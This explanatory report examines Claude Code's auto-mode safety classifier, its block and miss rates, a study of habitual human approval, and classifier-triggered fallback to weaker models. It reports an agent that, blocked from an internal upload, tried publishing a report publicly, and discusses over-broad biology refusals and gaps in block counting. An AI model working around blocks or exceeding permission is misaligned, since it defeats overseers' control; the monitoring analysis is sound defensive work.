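In auto mode, the classifier interprets both a list of rules and an open-ended standard. The list has more than twenty rules about what to block, covering destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, relying on untrusted sources, and skipping reviews or interfering with other people's work. The open-ended standard is whether the user authorized the action. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of the code), the classifier should stop it from deleting those on a shared server, because the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine.

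The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these so that the agent could not lead the classifier to a bad decision.

It reviews each action in up to two stages. A quick check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check reconsiders whatever the first one flags. Anthropic measured how often it wrongly blocked actions on a set of 10,000 actions by its employees' agents, and how often it failed to block them on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far.

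| | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage prevents about 810 false blocks in every 10,000 harmless actions, but it also lets through about ten more of every 100 dangerous actions.

A blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of working around the block. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. The classifier stopped it, and the user decided what to do next.

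If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present to take over, it ends the run. Stopping is usually much safer for Claude Code than for an aircraft, though it can leave a task half finished.

Both limits count only blocked actions, so an agent could do serious damage through actions the classifier allows without adding to either count.

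### How often false blocks would stop the agent

At a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent doing only harmless work would take about 5,000 reviewed actions, on average, to collect twenty false blocks. The chance that three given actions in a row are all falsely blocked is 0.004³, or about 6 in 100 million. If these figures were realistic, almost every stop would mean that the agent had been trying something dangerous.

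The second calculation assumes that each block is independent of the last, which is unlikely. After a false block, the agent still has the same goal, so its next attempt will probably resemble the first. The same classifier then evaluates that attempt using the same rules and user messages. If it misinterpreted the user's request the first time, it will probably do so again.

The classifier's limited view can have the same effect. Suppose an agent correctly looks up the number of a job that the user wants to cancel. The classifier sees the number but not the search result it came from, so it can't tell whether the agent found the number or made it up, and it still won't be able to tell on the second and third attempts.

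The table shows how much this could matter by keeping the chance of a first false block at 0.4 per cent and varying the chance that the next attempt is blocked too. Only the first row uses Anthropic's rate throughout.

| Chance that another false block follows | Chance of three in a row, starting at a given action | Expected number in 5,000 reviewed actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (independent) | 6 in 100 million | 0.0003 |
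| 10% | 4 in 100,000 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 5 |

If half of all repeat attempts failed, the user would face about five unnecessary stops in the time the original calculation gives for reaching twenty false blocks. The limit of three would then matter far more in practice than the limit of twenty.

Recorded sessions give some indirect evidence that problems tend to cluster. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* analyses 163 coding-agent sessions and finds that knowing about earlier errors improves predictions of later ones. The test used 78 sessions with only 52 errors, and the paper calls the analysis exploratory. The errors studied were also the agents' own, not false blocks.

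Clustering is also why a limit on consecutive blocks makes sense. An agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want will probably be blocked several times in quick succession, whereas twenty blocks scattered over a long day may be normal. But the user can't tell from three blocks in a row whether the agent or the classifier is making the mistake.

The software company Gusto found at least one block in about 10 per cent of its sessions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful, but false blocks alone could produce the same figure. At a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent, a session with 26 reviewed actions has a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one. To show that the blocks were useful, someone would have to check what the agents had been trying to do.

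### Habitual approval

To test how well people review single commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it was measuring. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the request.

The testers rejected the command 143 times, or in 13.6 per cent of sessions. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them caught, so readers can calculate how many both caught and how many neither did.

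| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed if their mistakes had been independent of its mistakes. A second check adds little if it fails on the same cases as the first, as with reactor channels that share a weakness.

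The testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more requests. This is consistent with *habitual approval*, where people learn that the answer is nearly always yes and stop reading. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Outside the study, Claude Code's users reject 3 per cent of individual permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents before starting work. A plan comes up less often and covers the whole task, and the user may already have an opinion about it. But the gap doesn't prove that people review plans more carefully, because a plan may contain more to disagree with. Most individual commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

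If the difference does reflect attention, developers should ask people fewer, larger questions. Individual actions would still need a check, because an approved plan would not cover a dangerous command that nobody expected when the agent wrote the plan.

The same habit could weaken auto mode's own handover. After three blocks in a row, the user is back to reviewing single requests, which people usually approve. A sudden stop may make users look harder, but the 3 per cent figure covers all requests, so it doesn't show whether that happens.

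### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they lost nothing by approving a bad command. A programmer who could lose a week's work might read commands more carefully.

The planted commands may also have been easy for the classifier to catch, because they were clearly dangerous and its mistakes in real use tend to be about permission. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that had got through, it found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, "clean up the PR" asks the agent to tidy a proposed change to the code, but doesn't permit it to overwrite the project's history.

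The earlier 17 per cent miss rate may therefore be a better guide to such cases, but it comes from only 52 cases, of which about nine got through. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Some of these cases were in the sample because an employee had rejected the action, so a careful person can catch things that the classifier misses. Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action, and that it should not replace careful review of critical infrastructure.

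Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to ordinary use than the tester study, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A model also graded the harm.

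Independent researchers have concentrated on unclear permission. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluated auto mode on tasks that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorized. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested several coding agents at steps they were not supposed to take. Claude Code reached a destructive step in 15 runs, asked a person in 11 of them and destroyed no data in any. This is encouraging, but with only 15 runs, the true rate of destruction could still be almost one in five.

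Other developers face the same choice. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a permission mode called Auto-review and another that gives the agent full access. Trinh and colleagues note that Codex and another coding tool, Cursor, also have interactive modes in which the agent can ask the user questions. They say that agents rarely use such features at the right time.

Anthropic began making auto mode the default on 14 August 2026, first for individual and team subscriptions. By 12 November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Runs without a user still start in manual mode.

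### Passing a request to a less capable model

Anthropic uses classifiers to check each request to Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models. If they block a request, a less capable model may answer instead. This is meant to prevent harm that Fable 5's greater capability could make possible, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* describes the reverse design, in which a struggling model passes its work to a stronger one.

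Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists four subject areas that can trigger a switch: techniques for attacking computer systems, biology that could be used for good or harm, attempts to copy the model's abilities by extracting its reasoning, and some technical work on building advanced language models. Biology requests go to Claude Opus 5, and requests about computer attacks go to the older Opus 4.8.

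The subject areas are listed, but the classifiers have to judge whether a request belongs to one. They examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user did not write can trigger the fallback.

When Anthropic switches a conversation to another model, it shows the user a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with the replacement until the user switches back. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a refused request pauses the conversation.

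Developers who build their own products on these models have to set up fallback themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that only a classifier's refusal triggers the fallback. If Fable 5 is overloaded or has a technical fault, the developer gets an error, even though another model might have been able to answer. After a fallback, later requests in the same conversation go straight to the replacement model for about an hour, which avoids paying for a refusal each time.

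The replacement model may also refuse. A developer can name up to three replacements, and if they all refuse, the system returns the last refusal. If a replacement is overloaded, the system skips that attempt and returns the earlier refusal. Anthropic advises developers to reserve enough capacity for the number of refusals they expect. As with Waymo's remote assistants, a fallback that can handle normal demand may fail when many requests need it at once.

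### False triggers and the August 2026 change

Anthropic warns Fable 5's users to expect "high fallback rates" on cybersecurity work, without giving a number. The company charges for some refusals that arrive before the model has written anything, but only in the areas where it measured the fewest false triggers as of September 2026. Those areas include biology but not cybersecurity, so harmless requests about cybersecurity are presumably more likely to set off the fallback.

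Fable 5's biology trigger was far broader at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company blocked almost all biology questions, knowing that many would be harmless. The company reasoned that misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

The fallback made this choice easier to defend because someone asking about a blood test still got an answer, though from a weaker model. Without the fallback, each false trigger would have left the user with no answer.

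On 6 August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the trigger. It rewrote its rules for which biology content to block, described the harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and biology lessons should now usually stay with Fable 5. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic does not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research.

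If the new classifier still catches everything that the old one was right to catch, at least 85 per cent of the earlier fallbacks in those tests were false. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use material. But its announcement doesn't include the rate of missed triggers before and after the change, so the effect on safety is harder to judge than the improvement for ordinary users.

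Researchers with a legitimate need can use some Anthropic models with looser biology checks if their organization is approved through the company's Life Sciences Verification Program. The trigger then depends partly on who is asking, which helps when the same question could come from a vaccine developer or someone planning an attack.

The right list of triggers also depends on the model, so each new model needs its own. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 does not fall back to another model on biology questions, because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks. Its successor, Opus 5.5, is better at biology and falls back to Opus 5 on them. Both models block attempts to extract their reasoning, without passing them to another model.

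Fallbacks can also distort measurements of what a model can do. If Opus 4.8 answers some of the questions in a test of Fable 5, the score partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* explains that the institute's testing tool records which model produced each answer. Without a fallback, a refusal typically scores zero, the same as a failed attempt, so the tool also lets testers mark a refusal as an error.
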